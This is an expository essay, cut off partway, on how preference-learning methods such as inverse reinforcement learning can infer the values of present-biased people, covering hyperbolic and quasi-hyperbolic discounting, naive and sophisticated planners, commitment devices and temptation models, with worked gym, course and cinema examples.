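# Learning the preferences of people who are present-biased and who restrict their own options

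## Present bias and the task of learning preferences

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do. Economists do it with purchase records, and social networking sites do it when they use someone's past behaviour to pick the next post to show. The learner is whoever or whatever draws the inference, usually an algorithm. Most methods assume that people choose what they want, apart from some mistakes. That assumption is unreliable for people who plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. If someone buys a gym membership and never goes, the purchase suggests that they want to exercise and the months of absence suggest that they don't, so the learner has to decide what they want.

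In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract of more than 70 dollars went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over 17 dollars a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them 10 dollars a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. At the standard fee of 85 dollars, the contract is cheaper than the pass only for members who go at least nine times a month. A learner who sees only the contracts and assumes that people forecast their own attendance correctly would therefore conclude that members go about twice a week, which is about double the true rate. DellaVigna and Malmendier note that they would have drawn much the same conclusion without the attendance records.

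It is less clear why people buy these contracts. Some may dislike paying at the door, forget to cancel, or give in to a salesman. Others may expect to be reluctant to go, and buy a membership to encourage themselves, since each visit is free once they have paid the fee. But users also expected to make 9.50 visits a month and made 4.17, and a dislike of paying at the door does not explain that error. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, either about future self-control or about how efficiently one will complete tasks that take effort, though they grant that pressure from club staff could account for most of their findings.

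### Running a model of choice backwards

The standard terms for problems like this in machine learning are state, action, reward and policy. A state is a situation the person can be in, such as standing at the gym with a membership card. An action is something the person can do in that state, and it leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. Each step brings a reward, a number for how good or bad that step is in itself for the person. The effort of a workout is a negative reward, and better health later is a positive one. A policy gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state.

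Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary planning, which goes from rewards to a policy. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner needs a behavioural model, a rule that maps a reward function to the policy of a person who has those rewards. It then looks for rewards that would have produced the observed behaviour. Usually more than one reward function fits, so Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to assign a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one.

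How much the behavioural model matters depends on what the learner is for. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish imitation from preference elicitation. A machine that only has to copy a skilled driver can use rewards the driver never had, as long as they produce the right driving, but a machine meant to find out what somebody wants has to infer that person's actual preferences.

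Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so the usual behavioural model adds noise. A noisily rational person (machine-learning papers also say Boltzmann-rational) chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a)),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\alpha = 0$ every choice is random, and as $\alpha$ grows the person approaches perfect maximisation. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), called the most popular formulation of the day, assumes a randomising chooser of much the same sort.

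A member at the gym door can either exercise, which has value $V$ to her, or go home, which has value 0. If she exercises one evening in ten, the odds are 1 to 9, and the rule gives $\alpha V = \ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2. $V$ is negative for any positive $\alpha$ the learner assumes, because a noisily rational person who gained from exercising would do it more than half the time. With plenty of data, the learner therefore infers that she would rather not exercise.

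The learner can also keep the belief that she values exercise and explain the skipped evenings as randomness, by lowering $\alpha$. This happens mainly when there is little data or when the learner has strong prior reason to think she wants to exercise. If she would normally exercise nine evenings in ten, the probability of three skipped evenings in a row is one in a thousand; if her decision is close to a coin toss, it is about one in eight. But this explanation is wrong too, because she skips the gym dependably and for the same reason each time, so a learner that treats her choices as mostly random will predict her next evening badly.

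Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. They also describe a diner who stops twice at a donut shop and once reaches a vegetarian café. A learner whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers a taste for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Evans et al. instead include lapses like the donut stops in the model of behaviour, which requires a description of how they come about.

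### How people weigh later rewards

Most researchers describe present bias in terms of discounting. People generally give a reward less weight the further away it is. A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay $t$, with a weight of 1 for a reward now. This literature mostly uses three discount functions.

Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each extra period of waiting reduces the reward's value by the same proportion, whether that period starts tonight or in ten years. Nearly all inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting.

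Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how steeply value falls. The proportional rate of loss is $k/(1+kt)$, which is highest at first and shrinks as the delay grows, whereas exponential discounting has a constant rate. The hyperbolic form came from experiments on animals, and psychologists later found that roughly the same curve describes people.

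Quasi-hyperbolic discounting simplifies hyperbolic discounting but keeps the feature economists mostly care about, the extra weight on the present. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward $t$ periods later has weight $\beta\delta^t$. The parameter $\delta$ is ordinary long-run patience, while a $\beta$ below 1 reduces the weight of every later reward by the same factor, which is the simplest form of present bias. Phelps and Pollak devised this model in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts within a single person, partly because it is nearly as easy to calculate with as exponential discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) introduced the term "present bias" in *Doing It Now or Later* to name the human tendency rather than one particular discount curve.

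The difference shows when a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow is compared with the same choice with both payments delayed by a month. Evans and colleagues use this example with the weight $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is in days. The table adds the other two functions, with the parameter values Laibson used for his curves, and treats a day as one period.

| Discount function | 100 now | 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days |
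|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.97 | 100 | 106.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 65.3 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

The exponential discounter waits for the 110 dollars in both cases. The other two plan to wait when the money is a month off, but take the 100 dollars when it is available immediately. They learned nothing new in between, and their tastes in money stayed the same. Economists use the term time inconsistency for ranking the same future options differently merely because time has passed.

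A value of $k = 1$ per day is unrealistically steep, since it halves the value of anything a day away, but any $k$ above 0.1 per day produces the reversal for this pair. When the person switches depends on the discount function. The hyperbolic discounter in the table switches to the smaller sum once it is less than nine days away. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter still plans to wait for the larger sum the evening before, and switches only when the 100 dollars becomes immediate. A learner who asked both people a week ahead which sum they preferred would get different answers.

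Costs work the same way with the signs turned round. O'Donoghue and Rabin ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, they think, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours. On April 1 most people would put the work off. With $\delta = 1$ the quasi-hyperbolic rule says exactly who: on the day itself the comparison is 7 against $8\beta$, so anyone with $\beta$ below 7/8 delays. (This is an appeal to the reader's intuition, not an experiment, although they do cite psychological research for the general pattern.)

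### Why only exponential discounting avoids reversals

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who discounts rewards by how far off they are, and who keeps reconsidering the plan as time passes, is sure to confirm the earlier plan only if the discount function is exponential. A learner that uses another curve to fit human data more closely must therefore still allow for these reversals.

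When two dates are one period apart and the earlier is $t$ periods away, how a person trades a reward on one date against a reward on the other depends on the ratio of the two weights, $d(t+1)/d(t)$. As the dates draw nearer, $t$ shrinks, so the person's tradeoff changes unless this ratio is the same at every $t$. If the ratio is always $\gamma$, then since $d(0) = 1$, the weights must be $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so that someone who divides spending between those two years in 1956 will make the same division a year later.

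The ratios also show which choices reverse. With weights $1/(1+t)$, the ratio of tomorrow's weight to today's is 0.5, and the ratio of day 31's weight to day 30's is about 0.97. The smaller sum in the example is 0.91 of the larger, which is between these ratios, so the ranking reverses. A choice between 100 and 300 dollars would not reverse, because the person would wait in both cases. Strotz's result implies that every non-exponential discount function leads to a reversal in some choice, but not necessarily in every choice, so a learner may watch a strongly present-biased person for some time without seeing one.

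Strotz also noted that a preference about a calendar date causes no inconsistency. A person may care especially about champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, and this preference doesn't change as the date approaches. Inconsistency arises only from weights that depend on how far the date is from the present, because that distance changes as time passes.

### One set of rewards, three kinds of planner

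Skalse and Abate combine these ideas in a small version of the gym problem. A person can buy a membership or go home. If she buys one, she can then exercise or go home. If she exercises, she gets the benefit one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit, and 0 for going home. A reward delayed by $t$ steps is weighted by $1/(1+t)$.

Before the purchase, buying is immediate, exercising is one step off and has weight 1/2, and the benefit is two steps off and has weight 1/3. The full plan is worth

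$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = -1 - 8 + 10 = 1,$$

which beats going home. Once she is at the gym, the effort is immediate and the benefit one step away, so exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -16 + 15 = -1,$$

and going home is better. The exact hyperbola is not essential here. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, the plan is worth 6 at the start and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym.

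So what does a person with these rewards do? The discount function alone does not settle it, because it leaves open how she deals with her own change of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish three answers. A resolute person sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises, although by then she would rather go home. A naive person makes the best plan from where she stands and assumes she will follow it. She buys the membership, finds at the gym that a new plan looks better, and goes home. A sophisticated person predicts this correctly. She sees that buying would lead to a membership she does not use, worth −1, and so she never buys. (She might well pay for something that locked her into exercising, if anyone offered it.)

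Strotz had described much of this under other names. His "spendthrift", who does not recognise the inconsistency, is close to the naive person. His "consistent planning" means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out, as the sophisticated person does when she has no way to bind herself.

Skalse and Abate prove that the three are equivalent for an exponential discounter, because such an agent doesn't change its mind. This is why standard inverse reinforcement learning needed only one notion of the right action. With any other discount function, the learner has to model how the agent plans as well as its rewards.

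*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that a learner must either assume a discount rate or fit one to the behaviour. With the rewards of the example, no exponential rate, however steep, explains why the naive person buys a gym membership and then goes home. Buying in order to exercise is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.59, and going home from the gym is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.53. The learner is left with the two bad explanations from before, that one of the actions was a random slip or that the rewards are different from what one would think. For example, it could fit the record perfectly by inferring that the person dislikes exercise and gets a reward of +1 from the purchase itself.

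The sophisticated person's record is misleading in a less obvious way. The learner sees only that the person declines a membership, which someone with no interest in exercise would also do.

Real people probably do not fit neatly into any of these categories. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, since only someone who expects to be tempted would want fewer options. They also observe that people repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. They think people show both sophistication and naivety, and they mention the partially naive person, who knows that she will be present-biased later but underestimates by how much. The health-club members who expected nine or ten visits a month and made four could be partially or fully naive; the gap between forecast and attendance is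 not enough to tell which.

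## Why limiting one's own options can be rational

The sophisticated person in the gym example stays away because she predicts that she would waste the membership. Suppose the gym also sold a contract that made it impossible to leave without exercising. She would pay for it, which is odd, because in the usual theory of choice an extra option never hurts. Economists call the set of options from which someone will choose later a menu. Someone with a long menu can still pick whatever she would have picked from a shorter one, so if she values a menu $A$ by the best thing on it,

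$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A} u(x),$$

then striking options off can lower $U(A)$ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

This argument assumes that she will choose from the menu by the same ranking $u$ that she uses to judge it now. That is false for a present-biased person, who prefers exercising to going home when she signs up for the gym but prefers going home once she is there. She can therefore have a good reason to make a commitment, a restriction or penalty she places on her own later choices. The argument also assumes that options she doesn't choose have no effect on her, which some economists doubt.

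### What a lock-in is worth

Skalse and Abate do not include such a contract in their example, but we can use their rewards to calculate how much each person would pay for one. With the contract, buying a membership leads to exercise, a plan worth 1 at the start. Without it, the best the sophisticated person can do is stay away, which is worth 0, so she would pay up to 1 unit at the start. The naive person would pay nothing because she expects to exercise anyway. A time-consistent person would also pay nothing, since she will carry out whatever she plans.

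A learner should not treat this price as a measure of how strong the temptation will be. With the earlier quasi-hyperbolic weights, exercise again falls short by 1 unit at the gym, but the plan is worth 6 at the start, so she would pay up to 6 for the same contract.

A penalty can work as well as a lock-in. Any fee above 1 unit, due on the spot, makes going home worse than exercising, and the sophisticated person never has to pay it. A partially naive person can set the fee too low. Suppose she expects her $\beta$ at the gym to be 0.52, but it will be 0.5. She predicts that exercising will be only 0.4 worse than going home, so she signs up for a fee of 0.5. On the day, exercising is 1 worse, so she goes home and pays. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment can harm people who choose the wrong contract, and presents evidence that people often do.

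### Restrictions that help people who would not ask for them

The naive person wouldn't pay for a lock-in, but she would gain from one by her own ranking at the start, because without it she ends up with an unused membership. Kleinberg and Oren introduced a model for studying such gains in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014). The model represents a project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps, each with a cost. Reaching the goal earns a reward. The person in the model is always naive. At each point, she adds up the cost of every remaining route, counting the next step in full and multiplying all later costs by $\beta$. She also multiplies the reward by $\beta$. If the lowest total exceeds this reduced reward, she quits. Otherwise, she takes the first step of the route with the lowest total and recalculates.

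In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has two projects to finish in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for finishing the course is 16. Her $\beta$ is 1/2, so she halves future effort and rewards, and the reward counts as 8. In week one she plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks, which seems to her to take 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5 units of effort. In week two, doing a project now seems to take 4 + ½ × 4 = 6, while leaving both for the last week seems to take 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she puts them off. In week three the projects take 9 units of effort and the reward still counts as only 8, so she drops the course.

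Suppose the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, so the student can no longer leave both to the end. In week two she compares a perceived effort of 6 with a perceived reward of 8 and does a project. In week three she does the other, which takes 4 units of effort. She puts in a total of 9 units and gets a reward of 16, whereas without the deadline she put in 2 and got nothing. A time-consistent student would have finished with or without the deadline.

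This student would not have asked for the deadline, because in week one she already meant to do a project in week two. A learner therefore can't conclude from someone's lack of interest in a restriction that it would do her no good. (Whether anyone else may impose it on her is a separate question.)

Repeated chances to put something off are the options most worth deleting. Suppose sending a parcel costs 1 unit today and the cost grows by half every day. With $\beta = 1/2$, tomorrow's cost always looks like three quarters of today's, so the person waits, and after ten days the cost is about 58 units. Kleinberg and Oren adapted this example from the economist George Akerlof's story about his own procrastination. They prove that if present bias makes the cost of a project grow exponentially with the number of stages, the project must contain a large structure of such repeated chances to delay.

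Kleinberg and Oren show that deleting every route to a goal except one good one can stop a person from reaching it. They suggest learning the violin as a real example, and the following numbers fit their account. The first lessons take 3 units of effort. After that, a pupil can train seriously, for 8 now and 1 later, or play casually, for 4 now and 7 later. Either way the reward is worth 16, and $\beta$ is again 1/2. At the start, the serious route seems to take 3 + ½(8 + 1) = 7.5, less than the reward's discounted value of 8, so she begins. After the first lessons, serious training seems to take 8.5 and casual playing 7.5, so she switches to casual playing and eventually reaches the goal. If casual playing had been the only option, the whole route would have seemed to take 8.5 at the start, and she would never have begun. She needs the serious option because she begins only if she believes,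 wrongly, that she will take it.

Finding the right deletions is hard in general. Tang and colleagues, and independently Albers and Kraft, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any set of deletions will get the person to the goal, so no known method is fast on every large project.

### Paying to remove something one would never choose

In the gym and course examples, a restriction helps by changing what the person does. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who would pay for a restriction even though she would do the same thing without it. In the morning, she decides where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. She may well resist and order the vegetarian dish, but resisting is unpleasant, so she prefers a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Her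 preferences do not change between morning and lunch, because she takes the effort of resisting into account when she compares the restaurants' menus.

Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu $A$ as

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here $u$ is how good a meal is when it is the only one available, and $v$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest $u + v$. The cost of self-control is the $v$ of the most tempting meal on the menu minus the $v$ of the meal she eats. If the menu has only one meal, this cost is zero and the menu is worth that meal's $u$.

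Let a salad have $u = 4$ and $v = 0$, and a burger $u = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| Menu | What she eats | Its u + v | Highest v on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Burger only | Burger | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the burger from the longer menu is worth 2 units to her, even though she would never eat it. Removing it would be worth more if it were more tempting, but only until its $v$ reaches 3. Beyond that, she eats the burger whenever she can, both menus with a burger are worth 1, and removing the burger from the longer menu is always worth 3.

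The formula follows from four conditions on how a person ranks menus. Three of them adapt the standard assumptions of expected utility theory. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, then the combined menu lies between them:

$$A \succsim B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succsim A \cup B \succsim B.$$

In the example, the combined menu's value of 2 lies between the other two menus' values of 4 and 1. Someone who judged menus by their best item would be indifferent between $A$ and the combined menu, but set betweenness also allows a person to prefer $A$. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking meets all four conditions exactly when some $u$ and $v$ produce it through the formula. A learner who knew the whole ranking could therefore recover $u$ and $v$ from it. Menus with one item give $u$. The learner could then find $v$ by varying the tempting item, because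 as long as the person resists, a burger that is 1 unit more tempting lowers the value of the menu by 1.

Gul and Pesendorfer point out that this account and Strotz's, in which the person's preferences do change, have the same implications for behaviour if she always gives in to temptation. Their implications differ if she resists. In Strotz's account, an option she won't choose is harmless, so she would pay nothing to remove the burger.

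The accounts also differ on whether the restriction makes her better off. If her preferences change, removing the burger helps the self who plans lunch but hurts the self who eats it, so it is never a clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has a single ranking of menus, and she clearly gains by that ranking. But this conclusion depends on her preferences being stable, and we cannot confirm that from her behaviour if she always gives in to temptation.

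Willingness to pay for commitment also does not imply weak self-control. The diner in the table resists the burger every time and still pays not to have it as an option. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the desire for commitment and self-control can vary independently, since the desire for commitment depends on how far $v$ is from $u$, and self-control on how far $v$ is from $u + v$.

Set betweenness is the condition most open to doubt. In the formula, only the most tempting item matters, so adding a cake to the salad and burger makes no difference if the cake is less tempting than the burger and she wouldn't choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer concede that temptations might add up. A menu of salad, burger and cake could then be worse than either salad with burger or salad with cake, which set betweenness forbids. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that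 the condition rules out plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may be important in applications.

### When the later self knows more

Set betweenness also leaves out uncertainty, an ordinary reason for wanting more options. People often don't know in the morning what they will want at lunch. Suppose soup is worth 4 on a cold day and 1 on a warm day, salad is worth the reverse, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Either dish alone is worth 2.5 on average, but a menu with both is worth 4. Kreps formalised this preference for flexibility in 1979. According to the summary of his result in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006), anyone with such a preference behaves as if she expected random changes in her tastes and would choose what was best once she knew them.

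A lock-in is worth less to someone who may need to change her plans. Suppose the gym member has a chance $q$ of being ill on the day, and exercising while ill would lower her utility by 46 units instead of 16. The extra 30 units are one step away, so they count as 15, and the locked-in plan is worth $1 - 15q$. If the chance of illness is above one in fifteen, she would refuse the contract even if it were free. She does better with a fee of 2 for going home. The fee still gets her to exercise when she is well, and when she is ill she pays it and leaves. That plan is worth $1 - 3q$, so she would accept it if the chance of illness is below one in three. A learner who sees her turn down a free lock-in should therefore not assume that she expects no temptation.

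Amador and colleagues look for the best restriction when the later self is both tempted and better informed. Their person divides a fixed sum between spending now, $c$, and spending later, $k$. How much she needs the money now depends on a number $\theta$, which she learns only on the day she divides it. In advance, she wants to maximise the average of $\theta U(c) + W(k)$. On the day, she knows $\theta$ but maximises $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$. Nobody else can observe $\theta$, so she can't write a contract that depends on it. She can only decide beforehand which divisions of the money to allow.

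Amador and colleagues fully solve the case of two possible levels of need. Suppose $U$ and $W$ are logarithms, the sum is 100, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. In advance, she wants to spend 44 if her need is low and 55 if it is high. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a free choice, she would spend 47 or 57. But if she limits herself to spending either 44 or 55, she will pick the right amount, because when her need is low she wants to spend a little more than 44 but not as much as 55. This works for any $\beta$ down to about 0.82. Below that, she would choose 55 whatever her need. For $\beta$ between 0.67 and 0.82, it is still best to keep two plans, but she has to adjust them somewhat to allow for her later wish to spend. Below 0.67, which is the ratio of the two levels of need, she should leave herself no choice and spend 50 in either case.

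When $\theta$ can take any value in a range, the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. If real need never exceeds 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8, someone with a need of 1.3 wants to spend as much as an unbiased person with a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. No real need would justify that much spending, so letting her choose freely at that level of need brings no benefit. The minimum rises as the temptation gets stronger. With logarithmic $U$ and $W$ and needs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum is 44 percent when $\beta$ is 0.8, and it binds half the time. When $\beta$ is 0.6, the minimum is 48 percent and binds 86 percent of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.5, she should always save half.

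The best restriction sometimes requires more than a minimum level of saving. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum is enough exactly when $(1-\beta)\theta f(\theta) + F(\theta)$ never falls as $\theta$ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here $f$ is the density of $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ is the probability that her need is at most $\theta$. Many common distributions meet this condition, and essentially all do when $\beta$ is close to 1. She then only has to put the minimum into an asset that she can't touch until later, such as the illiquid "golden eggs" that Laibson studied. If the condition fails, she can do better by also ruling out some intermediate spending levels.

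Their results also hold, with small changes, for people who can resist temptation with effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends that model to someone who expects temptation and is also unsure what will be best.

### Binding oneself or keeping to the plan

Commitments usually cost money or reduce flexibility, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person needs them. Their standard case is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being lured into danger. The philosopher and political scientist Jon Elster built a general theory on the story. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) reports his definition, on which a person binds herself when she acts now to reduce her later options, and when doing this is easier and less burdensome than taking the right option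 later without help. Elster thinks binding herself is the only remedy for someone who foresees a change in her preferences. On his view, preferring one option to another just means choosing it when offered both. So someone who decided last week to exercise, but prefers going home once she is at the gym, will go home despite her decision.

Verbeek retells the story with a bar called the Sirens, which Ulysses has to pass on his way home from work. Elster would advise him to take another road. Verbeek objects that this gives the decision to go home no role, because only the detour matters, whereas we ordinarily think that the decision gives Ulysses a reason to walk past the bar. Verbeek also follows Amartya Sen in denying that preference and choice are the same thing, a premise Elster needs to show that people cannot act against a preference. Scott Shapiro had proposed a compromise, in which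 a genuine decision removes the option of entering the bar. Verbeek replies that weakness of will would then be easy to cure, since anyone who truly decided to do the right thing would always do it.

Edward McClennen's alternative to binding is resolute choice, in which the person carries out her original plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational person deliberates in whichever way best serves her concerns, and that always taking the action that looks best at the moment is not the best way. Resolute choice is attractive in the gym example because a resolute person gets the plan worth 1 without paying for a lock-in. A sophisticated person has to buy one, and if she pays the full price of 1, she is no better off than if she had stayed at home.

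The best-known objection to McClennen uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking gains you nothing. McClennen and Gauthier accept that someone who did well to adopt the plan should drink anyway, which many people find absurd. The objection is weaker when the plan is to go to the gym, because the person who keeps to it still benefits from the exercise. Elster's doubt about whether she can keep to it at all is more serious in that case. In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, McClennen presents resolute choice as the answer to a very specific problem, the inconsistency of people whose evaluations don't fit expected utility theory, so present bias was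 not its main target.

A person may also be resolute only up to a point. Rabinowicz (1995) describes resolute choice as adapting one's preferences to a plan after adopting it, and proposes a "wise" chooser who combines foresight with some degree of this ability. Such a person would presumably restrict her own options only when she expected her resolve to fail. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. Someone who interrupts work on an important memo to surf the web has to stop surfing in time to finish the memo, but in their view she need not decide in advance when to stop, or keep to that time if she does.

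According to Verbeek, foreseeing a change of preference is not enough to justify a plan against it. Ulysses should decide in advance because he has reason to distrust the judgment he will have outside the bar. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who can't stand girls but expects to feel differently in a few years. Mark has no reason to think his later preference will be a mistake, so he should leave the choice to his older self.

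## Predicting what naive and sophisticated people do

To test a candidate reward function, a learner must predict what a person with those rewards would do, then calculate how probable the observed actions are under that prediction. Predicting what a present-biased person would do is harder than ordinary planning, because her behaviour also depends on what she expects her later self to do.

### One recursion for both planners

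Evans and colleagues cover both kinds of person with a single pair of formulas. Each simulated choice carries a delay $d$, the number of steps between the moment of planning and the moment of that choice:

$$P_d(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\alpha\, Q_d(s,a)),$$

where the value of an action at that delay is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

The first formula is the noisily rational rule, applied to a choice simulated at delay $d$. The second adds the discounted reward of this step, $r(s,a)$, to the expected value of taking action $a'$ in the next state, $s'$. The naive planner draws $a'$ from $P_{d+1}$, and the sophisticated planner draws it from $P_0$. In any state, both planners actually choose according to $P_0$, because the choice is then immediate.

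The delay is used both to value later rewards and to predict later choices. Both planners value later rewards at the delay $d+1$, because those rewards are further away, but they predict the later choice differently. The naive planner assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, from a distance, while the sophisticated planner knows that her later self will treat that moment as the present.

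In the gym example, with $k = 1$ and no noise, the naive person simulates the visit at delay 1, where exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and going home is worth 0, so she buys. The sophisticated person simulates it at delay 0, where exercising is worth −1, so she does not buy. In Evans and colleagues' program, one function chooses actions and another computes expected utility by calling the first. Replacing a single `delay+1` with 0 turns the naive planner into the sophisticated one.

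When choices are noisy, with $\alpha = 1$, the recursion gives the naive person a 68 percent chance of buying and the sophisticated person a 39 percent chance. Once they are members, both exercise 27 percent of the time. These planners expect their own later choices to be noisy. In Skalse and Abate's noisy versions of the two types, planners choose noisily now but expect to make no random errors later, and the chances of buying are 73 percent for the naive person and 27 percent for the sophisticated person. The sophisticated person is more likely to buy in the first version because she allows for the possibility that she will exercise by accident.

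### Four films and one coupon

Without noise, both predictions can be made by hand. For the naive person, the learner solves the whole problem again at each date and keeps only the first action of the best plan. For the sophisticated person, it uses backward induction. It first predicts her last decision, using the preferences she will have then, and next predicts the decision before that, taking the last one as given, and so on back to the start.

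O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon to see one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The cinema shows a mediocre film worth 3, then a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8, and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. The pleasure is immediate, so with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, she counts today's film in full and halves the value of any later one.

| Week | Today's film | What the naive person expects from waiting | What the sophisticated person expects from waiting |
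|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (week 4 film) | 2.5 (week 2 film) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (week 4 film) | 4 (week 3 film) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4 film) | 6.5 (week 4 film) |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left | no choice left |

A time-consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive person also intends to wait, and does for two weeks, but in week 3 she values the great film at 8 and the Depp film at 6.5, so she uses the coupon.

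The sophisticated column has to be read from the bottom up. In week 3, the sophisticated person would give in and see the great film, just as the naive person does. In week 2, she would know that waiting leads to the great film, which is worth 4 to her at that point, so she would see the good film instead. In week 1, she therefore knows that waiting leads to the good film, which is worth 2.5 to her now, so she sees the mediocre film.

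From outside, this looks like extreme impatience. An exponential discounter would go in week 1 only with a $\gamma$ of 0.6 or less, which means that each week of waiting takes away at least 40 percent of a film's value. But the sophisticated person puts the same weight on every future week. She goes early because she correctly expects to give in later. (The naive person's choice is odder still, by exponential standards. Waiting in week 2 requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.620 and going in week 3 requires one of at most about 0.615, so no exponential discounter would pick week 3.)

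Foresight has also left her worse off, since she sees a film worth 3 and the naive person saw one worth 8. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge this from a long-run perspective that weighs all four weeks equally. One might dispute that perspective, but it makes little difference here. In week 1 she values the Depp film at 6.5 and the mediocre one at 3, and in every later week she would rather still have the Depp film to come than have used the coupon already. She would commit herself to the Depp film if she could.

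Even a small bias can lead to a large loss. Suppose there are 25 weekly films, each a tenth better than the one before, and $\beta$ is 0.9. Next week's film always looks 1 percent worse than this week's, so the sophisticated person goes in the first week and misses a final film almost ten times as good. The naive person waits until week 24. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this result. If rewards and costs have an upper limit and the reward is immediate, a sophisticated person can lose as much as those limits allow, however slight her bias, while a naive person's greatest possible loss approaches zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. But the sophisticated person may do better if some future option is very tempting and has an even larger delayed cost, because going early can keep her from choosing it.

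O'Donoghue and Rabin think that some effects of sophistication are perverse and probably rare among real people. They also suspect that the unravelling might be weaker when people are a little unsure how they will behave later.

### Unpleasant tasks

The results change when the cost is immediate and the reward comes later. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same four films in an example where a person must write a report on one of the Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it. A time-consistent person writes it in week 1 and misses the mediocre film.

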